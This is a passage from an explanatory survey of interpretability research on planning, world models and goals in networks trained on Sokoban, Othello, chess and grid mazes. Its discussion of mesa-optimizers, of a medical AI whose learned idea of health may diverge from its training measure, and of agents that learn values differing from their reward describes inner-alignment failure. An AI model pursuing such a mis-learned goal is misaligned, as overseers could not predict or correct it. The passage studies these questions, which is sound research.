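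One of those uses is choosing between routes. If a box could go either right or down, the two short-term channels suppress each other at the box's square while each reinforces itself. Suppose right has a strength of 0.60 and down 0.50, and at each tick a direction gains half its own strength and loses half of the other's. After one tick the strengths are 0.65 and 0.45, after two they are 0.75 and 0.35, and after three they are 0.95 and 0.15. The lead doubles with each tick. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. When they set the kernels between the two directions to zero in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

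The network then uses the winning box routes to plan the agent's route. Kernels copy each planned push to the square where the agent must stand to make it, and other channels select the agent's next move.

To test whether the path channels carry the plan from one move to the next, the researchers erased what those channels had stored. At a given step, they replaced the channels' activations with ones computed from the previous picture alone, as if the network had only just started. This cut the solve rate by 57.6 percent, while doing the same to the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5 percent. To compare groups of equal size, the researchers also tested 37 randomly chosen path channels, which cut the rate by 41.3 percent. The path channels clearly matter more, but the 10.5 percent drop means that the other channels hold something useful too.

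Direct edits to the labelled channels also changed the agent's next move more often than edits based on the earlier probes:

| What the edit changed | Using channels | Using probes |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% | 20.7% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% | not tested |
| Next action, across the whole board | 99.7% | not tested |

The margin for boxes is small, and the error ranges overlap. The very high scores in the last two rows are less informative than they look because those channels sit just before the output, so changing them is closer to setting the agent's action directly than to changing its plan.

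The main structures also appeared in four more networks that the researchers trained from different random starting points, so they are not an accident of one training run. The account doesn't yet explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving the agent by one square sometimes changes which plan the network follows, and the researchers couldn't find out why.

### A world model and a value function in the same numbers

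A textbook planner keeps its transition model separate from its value function, so a programmer can change one without changing the other. Taufeeque and colleagues find counterparts to both in the Sokoban network. The extension kernels resemble a transition model because they encode that pushing a box right moves it one square to the right. The signals that stop a path at a wall are also part of this model, since they encode that the push is impossible. The path activations resemble a value function because their strength determines which routes the network keeps. Activations weaken along a route that runs into a wall, and at a junction the network chooses the route with the strongest activations.

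But the activations that act as values are also the plan. Raising the activation for "right" at a square adds that push to the plan and unavoidably makes it more likely to win. The same kernels extend a path into new squares and carry strength and weakness along it, so changing how value spreads would also change how the network works out where a box can go.

When the researchers reversed the negative activations in the wall experiment, the network planned a route through a wall. It may have stopped believing that the wall was solid, or it may have come to value a route it still represented as blocked. A textbook planner stores beliefs and values in separate variables, so a programmer could look up which had changed. In this network, the single number that changed served both purposes.

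The network does have distinct parts, however. Its target, path and next-action channels do different work, and researchers can edit them with predictable results. The network divides its work by direction and time, rather than between knowledge and value as a decomposition would.

### Why does the network take short paths?

The network usually pushes a box to its target by the shortest route. Its training gave it good reason to. Besides charging 0.1 points per step, the procedure discounted later rewards by 3 percent per step. If a level has one box left and the agent needs *n* steps, all of them pushes, the discounted score is

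11 × 0.97ⁿ⁻¹ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.97 + … + 0.97ⁿ⁻¹),

where 11 is the reward for placing the box and finishing the level. A route of 7 squares scores about 8.5 and a route of 13 squares about 6.5. Most of that difference comes from the discount, not the charge. An observer who knew the training reward and watched the agent play would naturally conclude that it had learned to value short paths.

Yet Taufeeque and colleagues found that the strength of a plan in the path channels doesn't reflect its length. All the candidate routes lengthen at about the same rate, so the shortest is normally the first to connect a box to a target. It then gains strength and suppresses the others, so the network doesn't have to compare their lengths.

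If that explanation is right, the network should choose a longer route that is given a head start. The researchers built a level with a 13-square route to the left and a 7-square route to the right, and wrote both into the network's memory with two squares missing from each. The network completed both routes and chose the longer one, because the activation along the left route came through the straight kernels and so arrived stronger. When the researchers left three squares missing on the left and two on the right, the network chose the shorter route.

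This is a test on one hand-made level, and the network would never normally begin with two half-finished plans in its memory. It does fit what the kernels predict. What it implies about the agent's values depends on which decomposition an analyst has in mind, and at least three are plausible:

- The agent values short paths.
- The agent values plans that it can complete soon, whatever their length.
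- The agent values only solving the level, and its planner has a bias towards whichever plan connects first.

The first needs splitting in two, because an agent can value short paths and still be bad at recognising them.

| What the agent values | How its planner works | Two squares missing from each | Three missing on the long route, two on the short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short paths | Compares lengths correctly | Short route | Short route |
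| Short paths | Takes the first to connect as the shortest | Tie | Short route |
| Plans completed soon | Finds them reliably | Tie | Short route |
| Solving the level | Keeps the first plan to connect | Tie | Short route |
| *Observed result* | | *Long route* | *Short route* |

The result rules out only the first row. In the other three rows, the first case is a tie, which the stronger activation on the left can break. An analyst might add a mild preference for straight lines to the agent's values or treat it as another quirk of the planner.

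Armstrong and Mindermann described this ambiguity, but here the mechanism is visible. All three surviving accounts refer to the same kernels and the same race between routes, but they differ over whether "connects first" belongs to the goal or to the planner. Speeding up one route, slowing another or weakening the suppression between them would have the same effect under each account, so further edits of this kind cannot show which account is right.

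Like many agents trained by reward, the network has a second output, the critic, which predicts the score the agent will get. The critic helps with training but doesn't choose moves. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues could predict the critic's output almost perfectly from activations averaged over the board, and they think these averages indirectly count the squares the agent will step on. If so, the network does represent the length of its plan, and the critic should give the 13-square plan a lower score than the 7-square one. Someone who located the agent's values in the critic would say that it values short paths but has a poor way of choosing plans, while someone who located them in the path channels would say that it is indifferent to length.

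An agent that valued exactly what training rewarded would pace, because it would lose only a few tenths of a point and the extra thinking time would give it a better chance at 10. So pacing doesn't show that solving the level matters most to the agent. Pacing is also compatible with valuing plans that are completed soon, because it delays the agent's moves without delaying its plan.

"Solving the level" may not even be the right description of the third candidate. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) describe a level in which the agent endlessly tries to put two boxes on the same target. The network plans for each box separately, and here the two plans conflict. The agent may have the goal of solving the level but fail to coordinate its plans, or it may have a separate goal for each box and no goal for the level as a whole.

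These distinctions would matter if someone gave the agent's goal to a better planner. That planner would always choose the 7-square route if it valued short paths, but could choose either route if it valued only solving the level. In a textbook design, an engineer could test this by moving the value function into a new program. The Sokoban network has no separate value function to move, because its preference for short paths is a by-product of the kernels that extend every plan.

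### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues say they have found an agentic mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that itself searches for actions that score well on an internal objective. They use "agentic" to distinguish it from an earlier claim that language-model architectures perform a kind of regression internally, which is optimization but not really agent behaviour. They present the network as the first clear example of what Hubinger and colleagues had described only in theory.

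In *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post about the 2024 work at the research organisation FAR AI, members of the team had already called the network a mesa-optimizer because of its behaviour, though they did not yet understand the mechanism. The 2024 paper expressed more doubt. It reported, with low confidence, that the network does not search by generating several plans, evaluating them and selecting the one with the highest predicted value. The researchers had looked for a number that gave the value of each plan and had not found one.

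The later study of the weights explains that failure. The network holds several candidate routes at once and chooses among them, but each route's value is the strength of the route itself, so a probe looking for a separate score would miss it. The 2025 evidence on this point is much better than the 2024 evidence, and it supports the claim that the network searches. The network generates routes, discards those that hit walls and selects among the rest.

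The claim about an internal objective is weaker. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an objective that the system explicitly represents, and the strength of a route is an odd candidate. It measures whether a path is possible, how soon it connects and how straight it runs, but it doesn't obviously measure how good the outcome would be. The team's conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, use the more cautious phrase "sort of a value function", although the next line describes the network as a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer. The 2025 paper had "transition model and value function" in its full title, while the version published in 2026 has the more literal title *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

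The paper also says that the network's learned values differ from its training reward because the path channels ignore length, though it calls the difference harmless. Such a difference would be a small failure of inner alignment. But it lies in the agent's values only if the agent values the strength of a route. If the agent values solving levels quickly and has a planner that judges speed crudely, its values match the reward and only its planning is at fault. The two-route experiment doesn't distinguish between these descriptions.

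Wentworth's retargeting proposal also requires a goal slot, and the evidence for one here is weak. In the 2024 study, a probe could partly predict which target the agent would fill next, with an F1 score (which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) of 54.3 percent. Editing the network along the probe's direction changed the agent's behaviour as intended in only 4.6 percent of cases, or 13.2 percent by a more generous count. The eight channels that mostly mark targets look more promising. Writing a false target into them might start a new path growing backward from an empty square, much as a mark in channel 55 drew the mouse to bare floor. As with the mouse, either a new goal or a false belief could explain the result.

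Such retargeting would also be narrow. *A Recurrent CNN Finds Maze Paths by Filling Dead Ends*, a short account of earlier work at FAR AI, describes a network that can connect any two points in a maze. The account calls this network technically a learned optimizer, but of little use for studying more capable ones because it can optimize such a limited range of goals. The Sokoban network is considerably more sophisticated, since it handles several boxes, revises its plans and uses extra time well. But its search is built from kernels for pushing boxes along rows and columns towards marked squares. An engineer might be able to change which squares are marked. Making the network keep boxes away from the walls, or visit every square once, would require different kernels and so a different search.

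## Recovering world models and look-ahead from activations and from behaviour

The Sokoban network held its transition model and its values in the same numbers, so researchers couldn't tell which of the two an edit had changed. A record of the world's present state may be easier to separate out. It is also easier to check, because researchers can compare the network's activations with the real position of the pieces on a game board, but have nothing similar to compare a goal with.

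### A board reconstructed from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can change several squares, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on such lists. Its only task was to predict a legal next move. The researchers didn't give it the rules, show it a board or reward it for winning. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. It hadn't simply memorised games, because the error rate was still only 0.02 percent when the researchers left out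 every training game that began with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 percent of the time, not much better than the same probes on an untrained network. Adding a layer to the probes cut their error rate to 1.7 percent, compared with about 26 percent for the same probes on the untrained network.

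To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations in small steps until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, without changing the list of moves. The network then predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced that board.

A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explained why the linear probes had failed. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, so a black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right up to 99.6 percent of the time. Editing also became simpler, since adding one of the probes' directions to the activations was enough to change how the network represented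 a square.

Nanda and colleagues scored each edit by comparing the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's top N predictions. Without an edit, the predictions contained 2.72 errors on average. Flipping a disc with the new method reduced this to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the older method. Erasing a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

This is stronger evidence than anyone has for a goal in the maze-solving mouse. The researchers located the information, and when they edited one square, the network applied the same rules of Othello to the new position. It is also clearer what the information represents. Activation in channel 55 could represent a belief about the cheese or a destination, because the mouse used it in only one way. Changing one Othello disc makes some moves legal and others illegal all over the board, which fits a record of whose disc is on the square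 much better than an instruction to play there.

The remaining choice of labels is harmless, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate "mine" and "yours" into black and white and get the same board. Beliefs and goals can't be translated into each other this way.

### Is the recovered world coherent?

Othello-GPT's internal board records the present state but is not a transition model. Nanda and colleagues found a related feature in the activations, directions that mark which discs the latest move flipped. Subtracting one of these directions cut the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, measured against a board on which the disc had not flipped. But the network can't build up the board by applying each move's flips in turn, because it has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. It has to work out the position from the whole list of moves at once.

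The network also doesn't always work out the position before it finds the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which a probe could read the whole board correctly with the earliest at which the network had found the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the network increasingly often found the legal moves at the earlier layer. Late in a game few squares are empty and most of those are legal, so a cruder rule may be enough. Editing the network's representation of the board still worked in these positions, with only 0.11 errors on average. The network therefore seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves, and only some of its predictions need a complete board.

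Whether such a mixture counts as a world model depends on the standard. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), by Vafa and colleagues, proposes a strict one. It treats the world as a finite automaton, which is a set of states with rules for which tokens (moves or words) are legal in each state and which state each token leads to. A model recovers the world if it can produce every sequence the automaton allows and no others. Vafa and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to exact next-token prediction, meaning that after any legal sequence the model allows every legal next token and no illegal one.

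The proof requires perfect next predictions, so it does not justify testing world models by whether their predictions are nearly perfect. A model can come very close to perfect prediction while representing almost nothing about the world. Suppose a model learns to describe someone filling a shelf that holds 30 books. The only legal word is "add" until the shelf is full, and then "close". A model that always predicts "add" is right 30 times out of 31, or about 97 percent of the time, without tracking how many books are on the shelf.

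Two states can allow the same next token and differ only much later. For example, distinguishing a shelf with ten books from one with eleven takes a sequence of 20 words, such as "add" 19 times and then "close", which is legal only if the shelf started with eleven. Vafa and colleagues illustrate a pair of states for which the shortest distinguishing sequence has four tokens and others have up to 30.

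By this standard, Othello-GPT's 0.01 percent error rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because it covers only the top prediction. A network could always rank a legal move first and be wrong about the rest. Nanda and colleagues' error count is stricter because it includes all the legal moves, but it still covers only the next move.

Later work has added evidence without closing this gap. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples, with up to 99 percent accuracy, and found that the features were very similar across models. They consider this much stronger evidence that the models learn the board. The similarity makes the board less likely to be an accident of one architecture. But features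 that match the board 99 percent of the time could still lead to impossible positions over a long sequence, because small errors can accumulate.

### Future moves inside a chess network

A chess network that receives the full board as input doesn't have to reconstruct it, so researchers can ask whether it represents positions that haven't happened yet. Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate program that searches through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies only the network that proposes moves, without the search program. This network has about 109 million weights and 15 layers, and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. Without search, its rating on the chess site Lichess is above 2600.

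Many positions don't require looking ahead, so the researchers selected ones that probably do. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and discarded any that a weaker version of Leela could solve. They also discarded puzzles that Leela itself failed, because they wouldn't have known which line of play to look for in its activations. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5 percent.

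In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black can only reply by capturing it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third. If Leela looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4.

They tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle while replacing one square's activations with those from the changed position.

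The researchers measured the effect in log odds, which is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a move with probability *p*. In the tenth layer, patching the destination of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. They also patched every other square except the first move's destination and the square they had changed. The largest effect among these 61 squares averaged 0.55, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to about 37 percent.

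Information about h4 must reach g6, where the network computes the knight move. Leela is a transformer whose positions are the squares of the board, and components called attention heads move information between them. One head in the twelfth layer, L12H12, often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. Setting this connection to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

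Other heads seem to compute what the third move would achieve. Some connect squares a knight's move apart, and others connect squares along bishop or rook lines. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, the researchers blocked information leaving that move's destination through the heads for the relevant piece, but left the connection for the move itself intact. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of these puzzles. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect.

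A probe given the first move's destination predicted the third move's destination with 92 percent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 15 percent on a network with random weights.

Together these results make a good case that Leela looks ahead in some positions. They don't show how often it does so, because the researchers chose puzzles where they expected look-ahead. The selection also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83 percent of the selected puzzles, against 47 percent of the original ones. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the reply landed elsewhere.

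Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play, so they couldn't say whether Leela compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested this on 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two good first moves about equal probability. Disrupting the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other, as one would expect if the network compares the two lines.

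Cruz also examined later moves. Patching the fifth move's destination affected Leela's choice in most kinds of puzzle, and probes could still detect the seventh move, though with low accuracy. L12H12 seems to carry information back from either the fifth or seventh move when the pattern of captures is right, which suggests a reusable process. However, Cruz says the experiments can't establish whether the network is planning or using sophisticated pattern matching. The Sokoban evidence for planning is stronger, because researchers traced how that network extends, rejects and chooses routes.

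### The missing aim of winning

Neither chess study located a goal of winning. Both found information about future moves, which a player needs whether it wants to win, lose or draw. The puzzles also couldn't separate what Leela plans to play from what it represents as best play, because the researchers kept only puzzles where the two were the same.

Leela's training makes the aim even harder to identify. This version learned to imitate the results of an earlier version's searches for winning moves. It may aim to win and look ahead to find out how, or it may predict which move such a search would choose and look ahead because the search did. Both descriptions imply the same moves and the same role for L12H12.

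Among the heads Cruz examines, L12H12 matters more in puzzles that end in checkmate, while L12H17 matters more in longer puzzles that don't. This difference doesn't show that L12H12 encodes a goal, because the head could represent that a line ends in checkmate without making the network favour that outcome.

Another candidate is the network's second output, which estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss. It shares nearly all of its layers with the output that chooses moves, though Jenner and colleagues studied only the move output. Like the critic in the Sokoban network, the second output makes a prediction, which is not enough to count as a desire to win.

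A more direct test would be to look for an edit that makes Leela try to lose. If the edit changed a goal stored separately from the look-ahead, Leela should find deep and accurate ways of getting itself checkmated, using the same heads to look ahead. If the edit only made its moves worse, it would more likely have damaged the look-ahead. Even a successful edit would not show whether Leela had acquired a new desire or was now predicting a player who wanted to lose.

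### Extracting a world model from choices alone

All of these methods require access to activations. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that for a sufficiently capable agent, its choices are enough. They make four main assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and the agent always sees the current state.
- The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other.
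- The agent accepts goals as input. A goal can have several steps in order, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, and can offer alternatives joined by "or". The number of steps is its depth.
- For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best agent would succeed 80 percent of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60 percent of the time.

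Let *P* be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The theorem states that the agent's policy determines an estimate *P̂* that satisfies

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with a probability of 0.5, the estimate is within 0.07 of the truth if the agent handles goals of depth 101 perfectly, and within 0.1 if δ is 0.5. Together, the estimates for every state and action form a transition model.

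The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose a mouse has learned to follow instructions in a maze with an icy square, where an attempt to step right succeeds with some fixed probability. A researcher who doesn't know that probability tells the mouse either to go up first and then succeed at most *r* times in ten attempts on the ice, or to go down first and then succeed more than *r* times. The mouse's first step shows which alternative it is pursuing.

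Suppose the true probability is 0.7. The chance of at most six successes is 35 percent, and the chance of at most seven is 62 percent. A perfect mouse therefore goes down when *r* is 6 and up when *r* is 7. The researcher can infer from this switch alone that the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. More attempts would narrow the range, but an imperfect mouse might widen it by switching too early or too late.

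The bets need to involve several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent which cares only about the immediate result of its next action may reveal nothing about the probabilities, because it needs to know only which action is most likely to work, not how likely.

The method's guarantee assumes that an agent is competent at every goal, which is demanding, but the method can still work when the agent fails at some. In a test with 20 states and five actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, which made the guarantee vacuous. The extracted probabilities were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

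*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or can't see the full state, provided that δ is below one half. The extension even covers an agent that can't tell any state from any other, because the goals still refer to the true states. Such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing anything about the world behind its observations.

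Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, criticise the demand for uniform competence. They prove that, for any fixed δ below 1, agents in a simple class of imperfect agents will fail at some sufficiently deep goal. They instead propose testing one transition at a time and certifying only the transitions that the agent handles well. This gives a tighter guarantee, with an error roughly proportional to 1/*n* when δ is small, but the tester needs the true probability or a good estimate of it.

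One experiment tested this in a maze with 625 states, using an agent that planned its routes on an incomplete map. When a key and a door were at certified transitions, the agent fetched the key and opened the door by nearly the best route. When a pen and paper were at transitions that had failed certification, it wandered and often got stuck in loops. The agent had a useful world model in some parts of the maze and a poor one in others, which a single verdict on whether it "has a world model" would hide.

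### What the theorem locates

Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't show where the world model is. They note that it proves that the policy contains a model, but not that the agent uses one to plan. Since the activations produce the policy, they must contain the information, but it could be spread across the whole network in a form that no edit could isolate. The theorem doesn't apply to the maze-solving mouse or the Sokoban network, because they don't accept goals as input.

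The paper claims several advantages over probing. Its method doesn't need the activations, works the same way for every agent that meets the assumptions, and doesn't rely on a trained probe that might supply part of the world model itself. The paper also suggests that some interpretability work is circular. It argues that when researchers edit a representation and the agent adapts sensibly, they have assumed the kind of competence that already implies a causal world model. I think this objection is too strong for Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues didn't have to assume that the network would predict the right moves for an edited board, because they tested it with edits that could have failed.

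Probing has an advantage over studying behaviour when an agent can't make full use of its world model. An agent with an accurate model but a bad planner may fail at so many goals that its choices reveal little about the model, while a probe might still find it.

### Each inference takes something as given

Richens and colleagues place their result beside two older kinds of inference:

| What the researcher knows | What the researcher infers | Method |
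|---|---|---|
| Goal and world model | Policy | Planning |
| Policy and world model | Goal | Inverse reinforcement learning |
| Policy and goals | World model | Extraction from choices |

Each row shows how to derive one item from the other two. The last two rows can't be combined to extract the world model from the policy and then use it to infer the goal, because the extraction already requires knowing the goals.

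The table also leaves out the planner. Planning produces a definite policy only if the planner is good, and inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes a nearly optimal one. The third row avoids assumptions about how the agent reasons, but the limit δ on its failures is a similar assumption about how well it performs.

This last assumption concerns what the agent achieves, so the theorem doesn't depend on what the agent wants. Suppose the mouse on the ice hated every instruction it received but planned so badly that it carried them all out. It would make the same choices, and the researcher would extract the same probability of 0.7. The sign-flipped pair makes goals hard to identify but doesn't affect this result, so in that respect behaviour is stronger evidence of a world model than of a goal.

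But the theorem recovers how the environment really works, within the stated error. To recover the agent's own beliefs, which may be false, Richens and colleagues instead assume that the agent performs nearly as well as possible according to its own model. The same procedure then returns that model. Whoever applies the procedure must now know which goals the agent is pursuing, because the agent's success in the real world no longer provides a check.

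An example from Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, shows why. A hidden condition determines which of two treatments can help a patient, and an experimenter controls how often the condition is present. An agent that wants to cure patients will switch treatments when the condition reaches a certain frequency, and that frequency reveals how effective the agent thinks the treatments are. Levine uses the example to explain an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that adapt to changes in their environment, which also assumes that the agent's goal is known.

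To add some numbers, suppose treatment A can work only if the condition is present and treatment B only if it is absent. The agent switches to A once the condition is present in 25 percent of patients. At that point the two treatments must be equally attractive:

0.25 × *a* × *v*ₐ = 0.75 × *b* × *v*ᵦ.

Here *a* and *b* are the agent's estimates of how often each treatment works in cases where it can, and *v*ₐ and *v*ᵦ are the values it places on the resulting cures. The same switch would occur if the agent valued all cures equally and believed that A was three times as effective as B, or if it believed that they were equally effective and valued A's cures three times as much. The switch fixes only the ratio of *a* × *v*ₐ to *b* × *v*ᵦ, so locating the switch more precisely wouldn't help. Levine concludes that without further assumptions, nobody can recover both the goal and the model from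 behaviour alone.

False beliefs and bad planning can be just as hard to tell apart. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent performs badly at a set of goals, an observer can invent a world in which the same behaviour would be good. For example, a mouse that keeps walking into a wall may know about the wall and plan poorly, or plan well but believe the wall is a door. For this reason, Lu and colleagues make no claims about uncertified transitions. In their maze experiment, they could guess which explanation was right because they had built the agent with a standard route-finding algorithm and an incomplete map.

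### What past behaviour leaves open

An agent's past behaviour may not reveal what it will do in a new environment, even if it plans perfectly and the observer knows its goal. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that the agent always chooses the action it expects to be best and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in its training environment.

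Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, which can be called A and B. Doctors want to use it for patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. Bellot and colleagues describe two internal models that the AI might have. Working through their equations gives these success rates:

| | Ordinary patients | Patients on the second drug |
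|---|---|---|
| First model, treatment A | 40% | 20% |
| First model, treatment B | 60% | 80% |
| Second model, treatment A | 40% | 80% |
| Second model, treatment B | 60% | 40% |

The two models make the same predictions about ordinary patients, including how blood pressure and recovery are correlated under each treatment. An AI with either model would give ordinary patients treatment B. For patients on the second drug, an AI with the first model would choose B, while an AI with the second model would choose A. No amount of data about ordinary patients would show which model an AI has.

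Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when such data can rule out a choice. In this example, B is certain to look better than A to the AI only if

*P*ᵦ(*z*, recovered) + *P*ₐ(*z*, not recovered) − 1 > 0.

*P*ᵦ(*z*, recovered) is the share of ordinary patients on B who had blood pressure *z* and recovered, and *P*ₐ(*z*, not recovered) is the share on A who had that blood pressure and did not recover. These shares are 0.4 and 0.2, so the result is −0.4 and the observer can't rule out A. The result can be positive only if more than half of the ordinary patients already had that blood pressure, and here only 40 percent did. Prediction therefore works best when the new situation was already common in the old one. If the AI learns that something about its patients has changed, but not how, the observer can't rule out any choice.

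This result is consistent with the earlier theorem about general agents because the observers have different evidence. In that theorem, the observer can give the agent many goals and watch what it chooses, while the rules of the environment stay the same. Here the observer sees the agent pursue one goal and must predict how it will respond when the rules change.

The uncertainty is also milder than the one Armstrong and Mindermann described. A hospital that has the AI could give it simulated patients on the second drug and see what it prescribes. Their ambiguity would remain after such tests, because it exists even for an observer who already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

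Bellot and colleagues then drop the assumption that the observer knows the agent's goal. Perhaps the medical AI was supposed to improve a measured sign of the disease but learned to pursue a slightly different idea of health. If nothing is known about how that idea relates to the measurement, the AI's past choices set no limits on what it might prefer in a new setting. If the two agree in at least 90 percent of the cases where the measurement is good, its past choices set some limits, though in this example they are too weak to rule out either treatment. Someone has to supply the 90 percent figure. A researcher might be able to measure it from the AI's activations, but would first have to find where they represent its idea of health.

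## Beliefs, plans and preferences read from language models

A language model is a network that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. Each run through its layers, called a forward pass, produces one token. The model has learned from a vast amount of writing about medicine, so it may well contain an idea of health. Companies turn it into a chatbot or an agent by training it further to respond as a helpful assistant would. Many recent models write out some reasoning before they answer.

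Finding a goal is harder in a language model than in the maze-solving mouse, partly because the goal often comes from the prompt. The mouse's weights made it head for cheese in every maze. A language model heads for a square marked G if someone asks it to, and for a different square if someone then asks for that. Its weights hold at most a tendency to adopt the goal in the prompt, and any preferences that affect how it pursues that goal, rather than the destination itself.

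The same weights can also produce many characters. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) explains that a typical chatbot predicts what a helpful assistant would say, but a prompt can make it speak as a villain who wants quite different things. A researcher who finds a preference therefore has to work out whether it belongs to the network or to the character.

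### A language model in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, in a setting much like the mouse's maze. They gave it a square grid written as text and asked it to get from A to G in as few steps as possible. The model saw the whole grid and chose one move at a time, reasoning briefly before each. The grids ranged in size from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 and in layout from open floor to dense mazes.

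The model made the best available move 97.3 percent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 percent of the time on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The model was therefore not relying on a habit like the mouse's tendency to run to the top right.

The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached G every time. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs. Of its non-optimal moves, 75 percent headed towards the key, though such moves were rare and some would have gone that way by chance. In a third layout, two equally short routes led to G and a useless key lay on one of them. The model collected the key in 67.3 percent of runs and reached G slightly less often than when there was no key.

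Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with its instructions. But their prompt describes how keys and doors work, and stresses that the agent needs the key before it can open a door. A model that fetched the key may therefore have wrongly expected a door, rather than been attracted to the key.

To see what the model represented, the researchers trained probes on its activations at the end of the prompt, just before it started reasoning. Each probe used these activations and a cell's coordinates to predict whether the cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. The predictions for all the cells formed a map. On 11 × 11 grids, a linear probe classified 39.1 percent of cells correctly, and a probe with an extra layer classified 75.7 percent. Othello-GPT's board also seemed hard to read with linear probes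 until researchers relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", so better labels might narrow the gap here too.

The maps usually marked the agent and the goal on several neighbouring cells, and they showed walls poorly. Even on the largest grids, though, the most likely positions for the agent and the goal were each, on average, less than two steps from the true ones.

Another set of probes was used to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. The best of them got the first move right 41.5 percent of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5 percent afterwards. For the first five moves together, the activations from before reasoning gave better accuracy, at 7.3 percent. The maps' accuracy also fell after reasoning, from about 75 to 60 percent. The researchers conclude that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the general layout towards the next move.

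A powerful probe might solve the maze itself instead of reading the model's plan. To guard against this, Arghal and colleagues made the probes predict all ten moves at once and checked that larger probes were not consistently better. Their baseline, random guessing, is easier to beat, since it gets five moves right only 0.1 percent of the time. Routes often run straight, so a probe that read only the first direction and repeated it would do much better.

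### Mistaken belief or weak goal?

An agent that steps away from G may not care much about reaching it, or it may care a great deal but be wrong about where G is. One way to tell these cases apart is to judge each move against the decoded map, which shows the grid as the agent represents it.

At each step, Arghal and colleagues placed the agent and the goal at their most likely positions on the decoded map and worked out the best moves from there. On average, 82.5 percent of the model's moves were among those best moves. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9 percent were correct on the decoded map. They infer that inaccurate representations, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, explain a substantial share of the failures.

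Their other figures weaken that inference. About 87 percent of the moves were among the best on the real grid, so the real grid predicted the model's behaviour better than the decoded map did. Moves that were wrong on the decoded map were usually right on the real grid, so many of the differences between the two are probably the probe's errors rather than the model's. Some mistakes would also fit a wrong map by chance, because two of the four moves are equally good whenever the goal lies diagonally across open floor. The probe also decodes the map before the model reasons, but the model can consult the grid again while reasoning.

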